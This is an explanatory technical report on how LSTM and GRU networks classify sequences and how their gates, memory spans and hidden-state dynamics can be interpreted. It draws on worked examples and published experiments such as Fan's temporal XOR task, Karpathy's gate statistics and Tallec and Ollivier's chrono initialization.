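# Interpreting gated recurrent networks: how gates and temporal dynamics produce a classification

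## How a gated recurrent network classifies a sequence

A gated recurrent network is a neural network that reads a sequence one step at a time and uses learned multiplicative gates to control what it keeps and overwrites in its internal state. The two standard forms are the long short-term memory network (LSTM), introduced in 1997, and the gated recurrent unit (GRU), introduced in 2014. To classify a sequence, the network reads all of it and then assigns it one label from a fixed list.

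A film review is a sequence of words, and its label is positive or negative. A heartbeat trace is a sequence of voltages measured many times a second by electrodes on the skin, and its label is a normal rhythm or one of several disorders. A season of satellite images gives one set of reflectances for a field each time the satellite passes, and the label is the crop that grows there. The evidence for the label is spread differently across each kind of sequence. A single "not" can reverse the meaning of the word after it, an irregular beat may take up less than a second of a long recording, and two crops may look alike for months until one of them flowers. In all three cases, the network usually gives its answer only after the last step, so it must retain anything useful from an early step until then.

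Transformers have become the dominant architecture for text. Fan (2026), in *The Homunculus in Deep Learning*, a master's thesis from Delft, attributes the continued interest in recurrent designs partly to how computation grows with sequence length. Standard Transformer attention compares all pairs of positions, so its computation grows with the square of the length, while a recurrent network's grows in proportion to the length. Newer recurrent-style architectures such as Mamba and xLSTM build on that advantage. The LSTM and GRU are still used in nonlinear system identification, which fits a mathematical model to the recorded inputs and outputs of a physical system. A paper in that field, *Generalized Gated Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear System Identification* (2026), treats them as the two canonical gated networks and builds a model that unifies them.

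### From the input to a class

Let $x_t$ be the input vector at step $t$ and $T$ the last step. For a review, $x_t$ is a learned vector that stands for one word; for a field, it is the list of reflectances on one date. A plain recurrent network, without gates, carries a single vector $h_t$ from step to step. This is the hidden state, and the network updates it by

$$h_t = \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b).$$

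$W$ and $U$ are matrices: $W$ weights the current input and $U$ weights the previous state. The vector $b$ holds constants, and tanh maps each entry to between −1 and 1. The state usually starts at $h_0 = 0$. Because $W$, $U$ and $b$ stay the same at every step, one network can process sequences of any length.

After the last step, a final linear layer called the readout turns the hidden state into one score per class:

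$$s = W_y h_T + b_y, \qquad \hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(s).$$

The entries of $s$ are the logits. The softmax function exponentiates them and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives the class probabilities $\hat{y}$. With two classes, one logit is enough, and its sign decides the label. The readout uses only the final hidden state, $h_T$. Some classifiers instead average the hidden states of all steps, which lets early steps affect the score directly. Fan chose the last-state version because it forces the recurrent state to carry everything the label depends on.

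Researchers introduced gates because plain recurrent networks learn such long carries badly. Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient of the loss $L$, a measure of the network's error, and the gradient that reaches an early state $h_k$ is a product with one factor for every step in between:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k} = \left(\prod_{i=k+1}^{T} J_i^{\top}\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}, \qquad J_i = \frac{\partial h_i}{\partial h_{i-1}}.$$

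Each $J_i$ is a Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of one state with respect to the state before it. Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio (2012), in *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks*, bounded its size by the norm of the recurrent weight matrix times the steepest slope of the nonlinearity, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the logistic sigmoid. If that bound lies below 1, the learning signal decays exponentially with distance. A factor of 0.9 per step leaves less than 0.003% of the signal after 100 steps, and the loss then provides almost no guidance on how to treat the opening of a review. This is the vanishing gradient problem. (The same product can also explode, but there a cap on the size of the gradient usually helps.)

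*Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) starts from a linear unit that avoids the decay. The unit connects to itself with a weight of exactly 1, so its content and its error signal both pass unchanged from step to step. On its own this unit works poorly, because the same incoming weight has to let relevant inputs in and keep irrelevant ones out, and training pulls it in both directions. The outgoing weight has a similar conflict. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber therefore added a multiplicative input gate and a multiplicative output gate, and the resulting network learned to bridge gaps of more than 1,000 steps.

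That design had no way to erase its internal state. In *Learning to Forget*, Gers, Schmidhuber and Cummins (2000) showed that on continuous streams, which have no marked points for resetting the network, the state may grow indefinitely until the network breaks down. They added the forget gate, which most later LSTMs include.

### The LSTM and the GRU

The LSTM keeps two vectors, the hidden state $h_t$ and a separate internal memory $c_t$, the cell state. At each step it computes

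$$
\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i) \\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o) \\
\tilde{c}_t &= \tanh(W_c x_t + U_c h_{t-1} + b_c).
\end{aligned}
$$

It then uses these values to update the cell state,

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t,$$

and calculates the hidden state from the result:

$$h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

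Here $i_t$, $f_t$ and $o_t$ are the input, forget and output gates. The logistic sigmoid $\sigma$ keeps every gate value between 0 and 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry, so each unit has its own gate values, and one unit can erase its stored value while another keeps its own. The candidate $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content available at step $t$. Each $W$ and $U$ contains learned weights, and each $b$ contains learned constants, for the gate or candidate named in the subscript.

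In the cell-state update, a forget gate near 1 with an input gate near 0 keeps the old value, and the opposite setting replaces it with new content. When both gates are near 1, the new content is added to the old, and when both are near 0, the cell clears. This update also makes the network easier to train. With the gates held fixed, the derivative along the direct path from $c_{t-1}$ to $c_t$ is $f_t$, so a forget gate near 1 preserves both the memory in the forward pass and the gradient in the backward pass.

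Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder–Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, proposed the GRU as a simpler unit with two gates and one state:

$$
\begin{aligned}
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z) \\
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r) \\
\tilde{h}_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h) \\
h_t &= z_t \odot h_{t-1} + (1 - z_t) \odot \tilde{h}_t.
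\end{aligned}
$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old state enters the candidate $\tilde{h}_t$. When $r_t$ is near 0, the candidate depends almost entirely on the current input. The update gate $z_t$ then controls how much of the old state and how much of the candidate go into the new state.

The differences between GRUs and LSTMs affect how each network can be interpreted. A GRU unit that keeps 90% of its old value must take exactly 10% of the candidate, whereas an LSTM sets the two amounts independently. Because each GRU update is a weighted average, a state that starts at zero stays between −1 and 1, but an LSTM cell state can grow well beyond that range. A GRU holds all its memory in the hidden state, while an LSTM can also hold information in $c_t$ that a nearly closed output gate keeps out of $h_t$ for many steps.

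Neither the LSTM nor the GRU is clearly better. In *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) trained LSTM, GRU and plain tanh networks of roughly equal parameter count to model music and raw speech. The three performed similarly on music, but both gated networks did much better on speech. On one speech dataset, the test loss was 2.70 for the LSTM, 3.59 for the GRU and 6.44 for the plain network. On the other, the corresponding losses were 1.26, 0.88 and 7.62.

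Papers define the update gate in two opposite ways. This report follows Cho and colleagues, for whom $z$ near 1 copies the old state and $z$ near 0 writes the candidate. Chung and colleagues later reversed the meaning by writing the update as $h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde{h}_t$, and *Backpropagation Algorithms and Reservoir Computing in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) follows the reversed form. Both versions describe the same family of networks, because $1 - \sigma(a) = \sigma(-a)$, so changing the sign of the update gate's weights converts one into the other. However, a reader who assumes the wrong convention will read a plot of gate values backwards. Chung and colleagues confuse the two in their own paper when they explain that gradients travel well if the gating unit is nearly saturated at 1, so close to 1 that it acts almost as a switch. That is right for a forget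 gate, but the update gate in their equation would have to be near 0.

Gates make a long memory possible without guaranteeing one, since training must also find useful gate values. In a GRU the gradient that reaches the update gate is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_t} \odot (h_{t-1} - \tilde{h}_t),$$

and its first factor has come back through the same chain of Jacobians that causes the trouble in a plain network. Fan tested whether this matters in practice. Each sequence began and ended with a token that was either 0 or 1, with irrelevant tokens in between, and the label recorded whether the first and last tokens differed. When every training sequence had this form, plain networks fell to chance at short lengths. GRUs and LSTMs lasted longer and then failed too. Fan next changed 40% of the training sequences so that both informative tokens lay close to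 the end, under the same labelling rule. GRUs and LSTMs now solved the original long sequences at much greater lengths, while plain networks stayed near chance on them even with a larger hidden state (24 units against 10). The task is artificial and the networks are tiny, so the lengths at which they failed should not carry over to real data. The experiment does rule out the idea that an LSTM has a long memory simply by virtue of being an LSTM.

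### Three steps through one cell

A single LSTM cell is small enough to follow by hand. Suppose it processes a review in three parts, favorable at first and then critical. The class is positive if the final cell state is above zero. The cell starts at $c_0 = 0$, so the forget gate has no effect at step 1.

| Step | Forget gate | Input gate | Candidate | Old content kept | New content written | Cell state |
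|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.72 | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.6 | 0.31 | −0.48 | −0.17 |

At step 2 the cell keeps $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ and adds $0.2 \times (-0.5) = -0.10$, which gives 0.62. At step 3 it keeps $0.5 \times 0.62 = 0.31$ and adds $0.8 \times (-0.6) = -0.48$. The final value is −0.17, so the answer is negative. The output gate does not change the sign, because $h_3 = o_3 \tanh(c_3)$, the tanh preserves the sign, and $o_3$ is always positive.

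The candidates at steps 2 and 3 are almost the same size, but the cell writes nearly five times as much at step 3 because the input gate is more open. The forget gate at step 3 also removes half of the earlier praise. In a trained network, that gate value depends on $x_3$ and $h_2$, so the last part of the review affects the result through both what it writes and what it erases. Dividing −0.17 into a share for each step answers a different question from changing a single gate, which can reverse the sign.

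### Inputs, internal parts and procedure

Someone who asks why the network called the review negative may want to know which inputs mattered. The usual answer is an attribution, which gives each input or time step a number for its share of the class score. An attribution might assign most of the negative score to the end of the review. It would not show how the network produced that score, and two networks with quite different internal workings could have the same attribution.

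A separate question is which units and gates carried the effect of those inputs. The natural way to test this is ablation, which means removing a part or fixing its value and seeing how the output changes. Recorded gate values are weaker evidence. A forget gate that stays near 1 from the first word to the last shows that a cell kept its content, but if the readout gives that cell a weight close to zero, the content had almost no effect on the class. Concluding from a bright patch in a plot of gate values that certain words drove the decision therefore uses weak evidence about internal parts to answer a question about inputs.

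The network also follows a general procedure across all the sequences it might read. The three-step cell keeps a running total, uses its gates to discount old and new content, and outputs the sign of the total at the end. For a trained network with hundreds of interacting units, researchers have to find such a short description, if one exists, usually by studying how the hidden state changes from step to step.

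Knowing which inputs matter can leave much of a classification unexplained. Fan's task is designed so that only the first and last tokens affect the label. In one successful GRU run on sequences of 100 tokens, the average update gate rose during training on the irrelevant tokens and fell on the tokens 0 and 1. The state also changed little on irrelevant tokens and a good deal on informative ones. So the network had learned to preserve its state through the irrelevant tokens and update it at the informative ones. This is evidence about the network's internal parts, but it comes from a single run, and average gate values do not identify the units that the readout relied on. How the network compares the two tokens is still largely unknown. A linear readout cannot tell whether they differ if the state merely stores them side by side, so the last update must combine the remembered token with the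 new one nonlinearly, but the gate averages do not show how.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the network computes, and plausible to the degree that it convinces the people who read it. It can have either quality without the other. For example, a network might classify heartbeat traces using a faint electrical hum that one hospital's recorder adds to them. If an attribution highlighted the stretch a cardiologist would have circled, it would be plausible but unfaithful, because the highlighting would be an artefact of the attribution method. An attribution that highlighted the hum would be more faithful, but the cardiologist would probably think it was a mistake.

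For this reason, expert approval cannot measure whether an explanation is faithful, even where it is a good measure of whether the explanation is useful to experts. An explanation implies what the network would do if an input or an internal part were different, so the evidence for faithfulness has to come from testing the network. For example, it is plausible and partly right that the three-part review was classified as negative because its last part was critical. As a complete explanation, however, this implies that it made no difference how much of the earlier praise the network kept. That is false, because a higher forget gate value at step 3 would have kept enough of the praise to make the classification positive.

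## Reading gate values and memory spans

The simplest way to study a trained gated network is to run it on a set of sequences and save every gate value. An LSTM layer of 256 units has three gates per unit, so 1,000 sequences of 100 steps give almost 77 million values, too many to read without summarizing them.

### Traces, averages and saturation

A trace plots one unit's gate against time for one sequence. It keeps the order of events but covers a tiny part of the network's behavior. An average by input type pools the gate values from all the steps at which the network receives the same kind of input, such as every irrelevant token in Fan's task. This shows how the gate relates to the type of input, but loses the position of each step and any differences between steps.

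Saturation statistics count how often a gate acts almost as a switch. If $g_t^{(m)}$ is a unit's gate value at step $t$ of sequence $m$, and there are $N$ sequences of $T$ steps, the two shares are

$$R = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[g_t^{(m)} > 0.9\big], \qquad L = \frac{1}{NT}\sum_{m=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[g_t^{(m)} < 0.1\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise. These shares separate cases that an average confuses. A forget gate fixed at 0.5 halves the cell's content at every step. One that alternates between 0 and 1 has the same average, but it keeps everything at one step and erases everything at the next. The fixed gate has $R = L = 0$, and the alternating gate has $R = L = 0.5$.

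*Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015) plots each gate by the share of time it spent below 0.1 and the share it spent above 0.9. The networks were language models that predicted the next character in *War and Peace* or in the Linux kernel source code, so the results describe networks that must produce an output at every step. Several LSTM forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which made their cells nearly perfect integrators that added up their inputs and lost very little. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell worked from the current input alone. No output gate stayed open or closed throughout.

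Gates in the first layer spent most of their time at intermediate values, while gates in the higher layers were often near 0 or 1. Karpathy and colleagues found this in all their models and could not explain it. In their GRU, the first layer seemed to barely use its previous state. They report that its update gates were rarely near 0, which is equivalent to rarely being near 1 in the equations of Cho and colleagues, where the convention is reversed.

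The same plot is easier to read for a small network. Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), in *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure*, made one for a GRU with 15 units that computes the value of nested sums such as "ten minus (five plus three)". Some units had update gates near 1 much of the time, which means they acted as memories, and a few did so more often as the expressions grew longer. A saturation share therefore depends on the test sequences as well as the network, so two networks should be compared on the same data. Hupkes and colleagues still judged such statistics "not easy to interpret". Gates that act as switches could allow a network to count or to run a finite-state machine, but one can't tell from $R$ and $L$ whether it does.

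### Cells that respond to something recognizable

Another approach is to look for individual cells whose activity matches something a person can name. Karpathy and colleagues colored each character of a text according to $\tanh(c_t)$ for one cell. One cell's value was high at the start of each line and fell steadily until the line ended. Other cells switched on inside quotation marks, comments or the condition of an "if" statement. The quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training passed gradients back through at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the network learned the behavior on shorter quotations and generalized it to longer ones.

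Finding such cells by eye is slow, and people tend to notice the cells that fit an idea they already have. Two tools, *LSTMVis* and RNNVis, make the search more systematic. *LSTMVis* (2016) is an interactive display in which the user selects a stretch of text, sees which hidden units are active across it, and looks for other passages with a similar pattern. The user can then check whether a unit that seems to follow noun phrases in one sentence also does so elsewhere. *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ming, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduces RNNVis, which clusters hidden units and words together, draws each cluster of units as a "memory chip" beside word clouds, and shows how the hidden state changes through a sentence. Clustering helps because a network may spread one feature over many units. Both tools display the hidden state, however, so neither shows directly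 which gate produced a change.

Researchers have read the gates and cells of a network that classifies crops from satellite images. Clouds often hide the fields in these images, and a useful network should ignore the cloudy ones. *Multi-Temporal Land Cover Classification with Sequential Recurrent Encoders* (2018) examines whether an LSTM with 256 recurrent cells learned to do this without a separate step for removing clouds. The network processes tiles of 24 × 24 pixels, and each cell holds a small map. For three cells, the paper shows the input gate, the candidate, the forget gate and the cell state at successive dates. Some cells changed gradually over many images, and others changed often. In a small proportion of cells, the internal activations showed the outline of the clouds in the image.

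A cloud-shaped patch is good evidence that a cell responds to clouds, but weaker evidence that the network filters them out. Filtering would require the cells that hold evidence about the crop to keep their old values under the cloud, with input gates near 0 and forget gates near 1, and the class to stay the same when the cloud was added or removed. The paper assumes that most cells contribute to the classification in combination, while only some are visually interpretable. The interpretable cells may therefore be a poor sample of the cells that determine the crop classification.

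### How long a constant forget gate remembers

A forget gate value can be converted into a length of time. Suppose an LSTM cell writes nothing new and its forget gate stays at $f$. Each step multiplies the content by $f$, so after $k$ steps

$$c_{t+k} = f^{k} c_t = e^{k \ln f}\, c_t .$$

The content falls to $1/e$ of its starting value, about 37%, when $k \ln f = -1$. The memory span is therefore

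$$\tau = -\frac{1}{\ln f}.$$

| Forget gate | Bias that gives this value when the other terms are zero | Memory span in steps | Content left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.4 | practically none |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 9.5 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 99.5 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 999.5 | 90% |

Gate values of 0.9 and 0.99 would have nearly the same color in a plot of gate activity, but the memory span at 0.99 is ten times as long. The usual saturation threshold also hides such differences, because it counts any gate at 0.9 or above as saturated. It therefore groups a cell that loses information within a word or two with one that could retain it for a whole chapter.

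Mahto, Turek and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-timescale Representation Learning in LSTM Language Models*, derive this span for an LSTM by assuming that the input is zero after some step, the hidden state does not affect the forget gate or the candidate, and the candidate has no bias. The forget gate then stays at $\sigma(b_f)$, and the span is $1/\ln(1 + e^{-b_f})$. A bias of 1, a common starting value, gives a span of only 3.2 steps.

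These assumptions don't hold when a network reads real text, so Mahto and colleagues estimate each unit's span by putting its average forget gate value into the formula. In a standard three-layer LSTM language model trained on the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text, the estimates ranged from 0 to 150 steps, and more than 90% were below 10.

Averaging the gate values can give the wrong span when the gate varies, because what survives depends on their product, and one value near 0 can erase everything. For example, a forget gate might repeatedly be 0.99 for 19 steps and 0.01 on the twentieth. Its average is 0.941, which gives a span of 16 steps. Averaging $\ln f_t$ instead, which follows the product exactly, gives 4.2 steps. Neither number describes this cell well, because it keeps almost everything for 19 steps and then clears.

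The formula can also underestimate a memory span, because a network can store a value by rewriting it at each step. Consider a single GRU unit with its update gate at 0 and the candidate $\tanh(2h_{t-1})$. It copies nothing, so its gate gives a span of zero. But if its state starts at about 0.96 or −0.96, the candidate reproduces that value at every step, so the unit can remember a sign indefinitely. Groups of units can do the same through their recurrent weights. Detecting this requires the eigenvalues of the whole Jacobian, which reflect both copying and rewriting.

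### Gates as changes of speed

Tallec and Ollivier (2018), in *Can recurrent neural networks warp time?*, give a reason to connect gates with time in the first place. They ask what a recurrent network needs if it is to treat a slowed-down sequence in the same way as the original. A plain network looks like one step of a continuous process,

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = \tanh(Wx + Uh + b) - h,$$

because adding this derivative to $h$ for a step of length 1 gives back the plain update. If the input runs at a speed $\alpha$, both terms on the right acquire a factor of $\alpha$, and the discrete update becomes

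$$h_t = \alpha \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b) + (1 - \alpha)\, h_{t-1}.$$

This is a leaky network, which keeps part of its old state at each step. For input at a tenth of the original speed, $\alpha$ is 0.1 and the state keeps 90%. When the speed itself varies, the fixed $\alpha$ has to become a quantity $g_t$ that the network computes from what it has read so far:

$$h_t = g_t \tanh(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b) + (1 - g_t)\, h_{t-1}.$$

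This is already a simple gated network. In a GRU, $g_t$ corresponds to $1 - z_t$, and in an LSTM it corresponds to the input gate, with $1 - g_t$ as the forget gate. The gate value is an estimate of how fast the relevant process is changing at that moment, and $1/g_t$ is roughly the number of steps for which the network retains its current input. For $g_t = 0.01$ this gives 100 steps, compared with 99.5 from the exact formula. If each unit has its own gate, different units can track processes that change at different speeds.

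The theory predicts which networks should handle which changes of speed. To test this, Tallec and Ollivier had networks of 64 units read random characters and output the previous character at each step, which is easy until each character is repeated many times. They repeated every character either a fixed or a random number of times. As expected, leaky networks solved the fixed version perfectly but not the random one, while gated networks solved both. Plain networks did much worse when there was more than slight repetition.

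This interpretation has two limits. Gates can slow a network's internal clock, but they cannot recover information lost between two samples. *Geometric Deep Learning* (2021) makes this point about sequences in which time contracts so much that intermediate changes disappear from the data. Learned gates also do not generalize perfectly to new speeds. In Tallec and Ollivier's test, networks trained on up to 50 repetitions fell from 100% accuracy to around 75% when the repetitions were ten times longer than in training.

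The theory can also be used to set the gate biases before training. If the longest dependency is about $T_{\max}$ steps, chrono initialization draws each forget-gate bias from $\ln(\mathcal{U}[1, T_{\max}-1])$, where $\mathcal{U}$ is a uniform distribution, and sets the input-gate bias to its negative. The units then start with memory spans of up to about $T_{\max}$ steps. When trained to add two marked numbers in a sequence of 750, LSTMs with this initialization learned seven times faster than LSTMs with a forget-gate bias of 1.

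Results on a real classification task were more modest. Tallec and Ollivier had LSTMs classify images of handwritten digits one pixel at a time, over 784 steps. Chrono initialization made no clear difference when the pixels were in their normal order. When the pixels were in a fixed scrambled order, which puts related pixels far apart, it raised the best validation accuracy from 95.4% to 96.3%. Long memory spans seem to help when the evidence is spread over many steps.

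*Time-Warping Recurrent Neural Networks for Transfer Learning* (2026), a thesis, reviews later analyses which find that the forget gate plays the main part in setting an LSTM's timescale, even under more general conditions than those of chrono initialization. The thesis itself studies whether a network's timescale can be changed after training. *Geometric Deep Learning* had already argued that if a new signal differs from the old one only by a constant change of speed, a trained gated network needs only its gates rescaled and can keep its other parameters. If this works in practice, it is better evidence than a plot, because it tests what happens when the gates are changed.

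### Assigning a span to each unit

Mahto and colleagues went beyond estimating spans and fixed them in advance. Their starting point is that the statistical dependence between words falls with distance $t$ roughly as $t^{-d}$, for some constant $d$. A single cell forgets exponentially, which is much faster over long distances, but a population of cells with different spans can approximate the slower decline. If the spans follow the inverse gamma distribution

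$$P(\tau) = \frac{\tau^{-d-1} e^{-1/\tau}}{\Gamma(d)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, then the average of $e^{-t/\tau}$ over the cells is exactly $(t+1)^{-d}$.

The estimated spans of the LSTM trained on ordinary English fitted this kind of distribution. The same model trained on artificial text, in which each word depended only on the one before it, had spans that clustered around a single short value. The estimated spans changed with the structure of the data as the theory predicted, which is a useful check on the average-gate estimate.

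The researchers then built a model whose second layer had 1,150 units with assigned spans, some of them thousands of steps long, and held the forget-gate and input-gate biases fixed during training. The gates still responded to the input, but the estimated spans closely followed the assigned ones. To test whether the cell states also followed the assigned spans, the researchers ablated a word in the input and found that its effect on the cells faded faster in units with short assigned spans.

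Units with different assigned spans also affected different predictions. When the outputs of 50 units at a time were set to zero, removing units with spans of about 20 to 300 steps did the most harm to the prediction of rare words, and removing units with spans below one step did the most harm to the prediction of very common words. A common word such as "of" often follows from the word before it, while a rare name may depend on the topic of the passage. These results are stronger evidence than a correlation between gates and words, because removing the units changed the output. However, they concern groups of 50 units in a language model, and a classifier that answers once at the end may divide its memory quite differently.

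The model with assigned memory spans predicted text slightly better than the standard model, with a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 59.69 on the Penn Treebank, compared with 61.40. The best distribution of spans had many more long ones than the standard model had learned, so the spans found in a trained network are not necessarily the best ones for the task.

### Measuring memory from the output

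A memory span describes how long a cell could hold something. Whether the output depends on what it holds is a separate matter. Madsen (2019), in *Visualizing memorization in RNNs*, measures that dependence with a gradient. If $s_t^{(y)}$ is the logit of the correct answer $y$ at step $t$, and $x_k$ is an input at an earlier or equal step, the connectivity is

$$C(t,k) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial s_t^{(y)}}{\partial x_k} \right\rVert .$$

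A large value of $C$ means that a small change to input $k$ would change the score a lot. The derivative includes the effects of the readout and every recurrent connection, so a cell that holds its value for 100 steps adds nothing to $C$ if no path connects it to the score.

Madsen applied this to networks that guess a whole word from its first few characters, which is a classification at each step with the possible words as classes. Overall accuracy was almost the same for the GRU (52.0%) and the LSTM (51.4%), and lower for a variant called the Nested LSTM (47.1%). The connectivity plots for the GRU and the LSTM differed more. When the word "grammar" appeared for the second time in a passage, the GRU could guess it after one character, and its connectivity extended to earlier words. The LSTM needed at least four characters. Accuracy by number of visible characters was consistent with this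 difference. The GRU did better when the guess had to rely on earlier words, and the LSTM did better once it had seen more of the word itself.

Long-range dependence did not always help the LSTM. Given only the first letter of "schools", it had strong connectivity to words throughout almost the entire sentence, but its suggestions were far from correct and had little to do with those words. Madsen warns that the comparison between architectures may depend on the dataset and the training settings. This caution seems right, because the comparison rests on a few examples from one model of each kind.

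Connectivity can also mislead, because a derivative describes only small changes. Suppose an LSTM cell has stored the answer to a yes-or-no question as a cell state of 5 or −5. The slope of tanh at 5 is about 0.0002, so the connectivity through that cell is close to zero. Yet replacing the input that set the state to 5 with one that set it to −5 would reverse the sign of the hidden value and could reverse the class. A gate plot could reveal this long memory, but the gradient would miss it. The norm also discards direction, so it doesn't distinguish an input that counts against the answer from one that counts for it.

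### When networks learn to use their gates

These readings all start with a trained network. Fan's experiments examine how the useful gate values arise, using the task in which the label depends on whether the first and last tokens differ. Fan calls this task temporal XOR, short for "exclusive or". Each training set has 2,000 sequences, and the irrelevant tokens come in eight types, numbered 2 to 9. For every sequence length, Fan trained each architecture 25 times, once for each combination of five sets of initial weights and five generated datasets.

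When trained only on long dependencies, the LSTMs did better than the GRUs at intermediate lengths, but both failed at longer ones. Both succeeded with mixed training, in which 40% of the sequences had their informative tokens within a window of the last ten positions. At length 100, intermediate window widths worked better than very narrow or very wide ones. A narrow window contains few irrelevant tokens, so the network gets little practice ignoring them, while a wide window reintroduces the long dependency.

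The explanation in the thesis starts from the update gate's gradient, which can vanish over a long sequence like the rest of the learning signal. The gate's weights receive it through one more factor. If $a_t$ is the sum that goes into the sigmoid, so that $z_t = \sigma(a_t)$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t} \odot z_t \odot (1 - z_t).$$

The gradient through a gate is scaled by $z_t(1 - z_t)$, which is 0.25 when the gate is at 0.5 but only about 0.01 when it is at 0.99. An early gate therefore learns little if it is already saturated, and it also learns little if the loss signal fades before reaching it. The signal passes through fewer steps in short sequences, so the network can learn from them which tokens to write and which to skip, then use the same gates on long sequences. Karpathy and colleagues suggested something similar about long quotations.

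Fan looked for this process by comparing two GRU runs at length 100, one trained only on long sequences, which failed, and one trained on the mixture, which succeeded. In the failed run, training accuracy rose while accuracy on new sequences stayed near chance, which suggests memorization. The largest gradient to reach each step during training was many orders of magnitude smaller at the beginning of the sequence than at the end. In the successful run, large gradients reached every step at some point in training. Accuracy first improved on the mixed training set but not on long test sequences, then rose sharply on both at the same time.

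In the successful run, the update gates came to copy across irrelevant tokens and write at informative ones. In the failed run, the gate averages for the two kinds of token were not clearly separated. This fits the explanation, but it is a correlation in one pair of runs. The runs also differed in their training data, so the comparison does not show whether the gate pattern caused the success or developed alongside it. A more direct test would be to hold the successful network's gates at their overall average and measure its accuracy.

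The average over units also cannot show how the network retains the first token across 98 irrelevant ones, because a single unit can hold the memory. If ten units all have an update gate of 0.9, copying alone preserves about 0.003% of a value over that distance. If nine units have a gate of 0.89 and one has a gate of 0.99, the average is still 0.9, but the one slow unit preserves 37%.

Gate values are harder to interpret in an LSTM. In one successful run, the average forget gate tended to rise on irrelevant tokens, but its behavior on informative ones was less clear. Fan warns against treating the forget gate as a complete explanation, since the input gate, the output gate and the candidate also determine each update. The size of the change in the hidden state, $\lVert h_t - h_{t-1} \rVert$, distinguished the tokens more clearly, with small changes on irrelevant tokens and large ones on informative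 tokens.

A larger experiment gives some evidence about what the networks had learned. It used two pairs of informative tokens, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, and four classes. The last token reveals the pair, so a network without long memory can still reach 50% accuracy. Fan added short-dependency sequences for the pair {2, 3} only. If these had helped only that pair, overall accuracy would have been about 75%. GRUs and LSTMs stayed above this, so the pair without short examples also benefited, though less than when both pairs had them. Swapping the pairs gave a similar result. This is plausibly because both pairs share the same irrelevant tokens, so a network that learns to copy across them can do so for either pair, but must still learn separately to write each informative token.

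These results show that GRUs and LSTMs can fail to learn long memories under one training procedure, not that they need short examples. Tallec and Ollivier's experiments suggest another solution. On a task that required LSTMs to reproduce ten characters after a delay of up to 2,000 steps, chrono initialization did far better than a forget bias of 1, without added short examples. Long initial spans let the loss signal reach early steps from the start of training, even though gates near saturation learn slowly. The same initialization might postpone the failure in temporal XOR. Real data may also differ from both tasks, because shortening a real sequence usually changes its content. Fan found this in preliminary work with images read pixel by pixel, where shorter versions of an image also contained less visual information.

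### Why a gate value alone is ambiguous

The readout may ignore what an open forget gate preserves, and the cell may also have nothing to preserve. The derivative of a class score $s$ with respect to one cell's forget gate makes both conditions explicit:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_t} = \frac{\partial s}{\partial c_t}\, c_{t-1}.$$

The effect of a small change in the gate equals the cell's content times the score's sensitivity to that cell. The gate's value is not a separate factor in the formula.

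The four example cells below are shown at the final step of an LSTM. Their input gates are 0, so they store nothing new, and each adds its readout weight times $o_T \tanh(f_T c_{T-1})$ to the score.

| Cell | Forget gate | Old content | Output gate | Readout weight | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| B | 0.99 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.99 | 2 | 0.01 | 2 | 0.02 |
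| D | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.52 |

A plot of forget gates would draw attention to cells A, B and C. Closing their forget gates completely would change the score by at most 0.02, while closing D's would lower it by 1.52. A is empty, the readout does not use B, and C's output gate blocks its content.

In a GRU, the importance of the update gate depends on the difference between the old state and the candidate, because

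$$h_t - h_{t-1} = (1 - z_t) \odot (\tilde{h}_t - h_{t-1}).$$

If the candidate equals the old state, the state stays the same whether the gate is open or closed. This is one reason the size of the state change can be more informative than the average gate value. It also reflects how much the candidate differs from the old state, although it doesn't show how the network uses the result.

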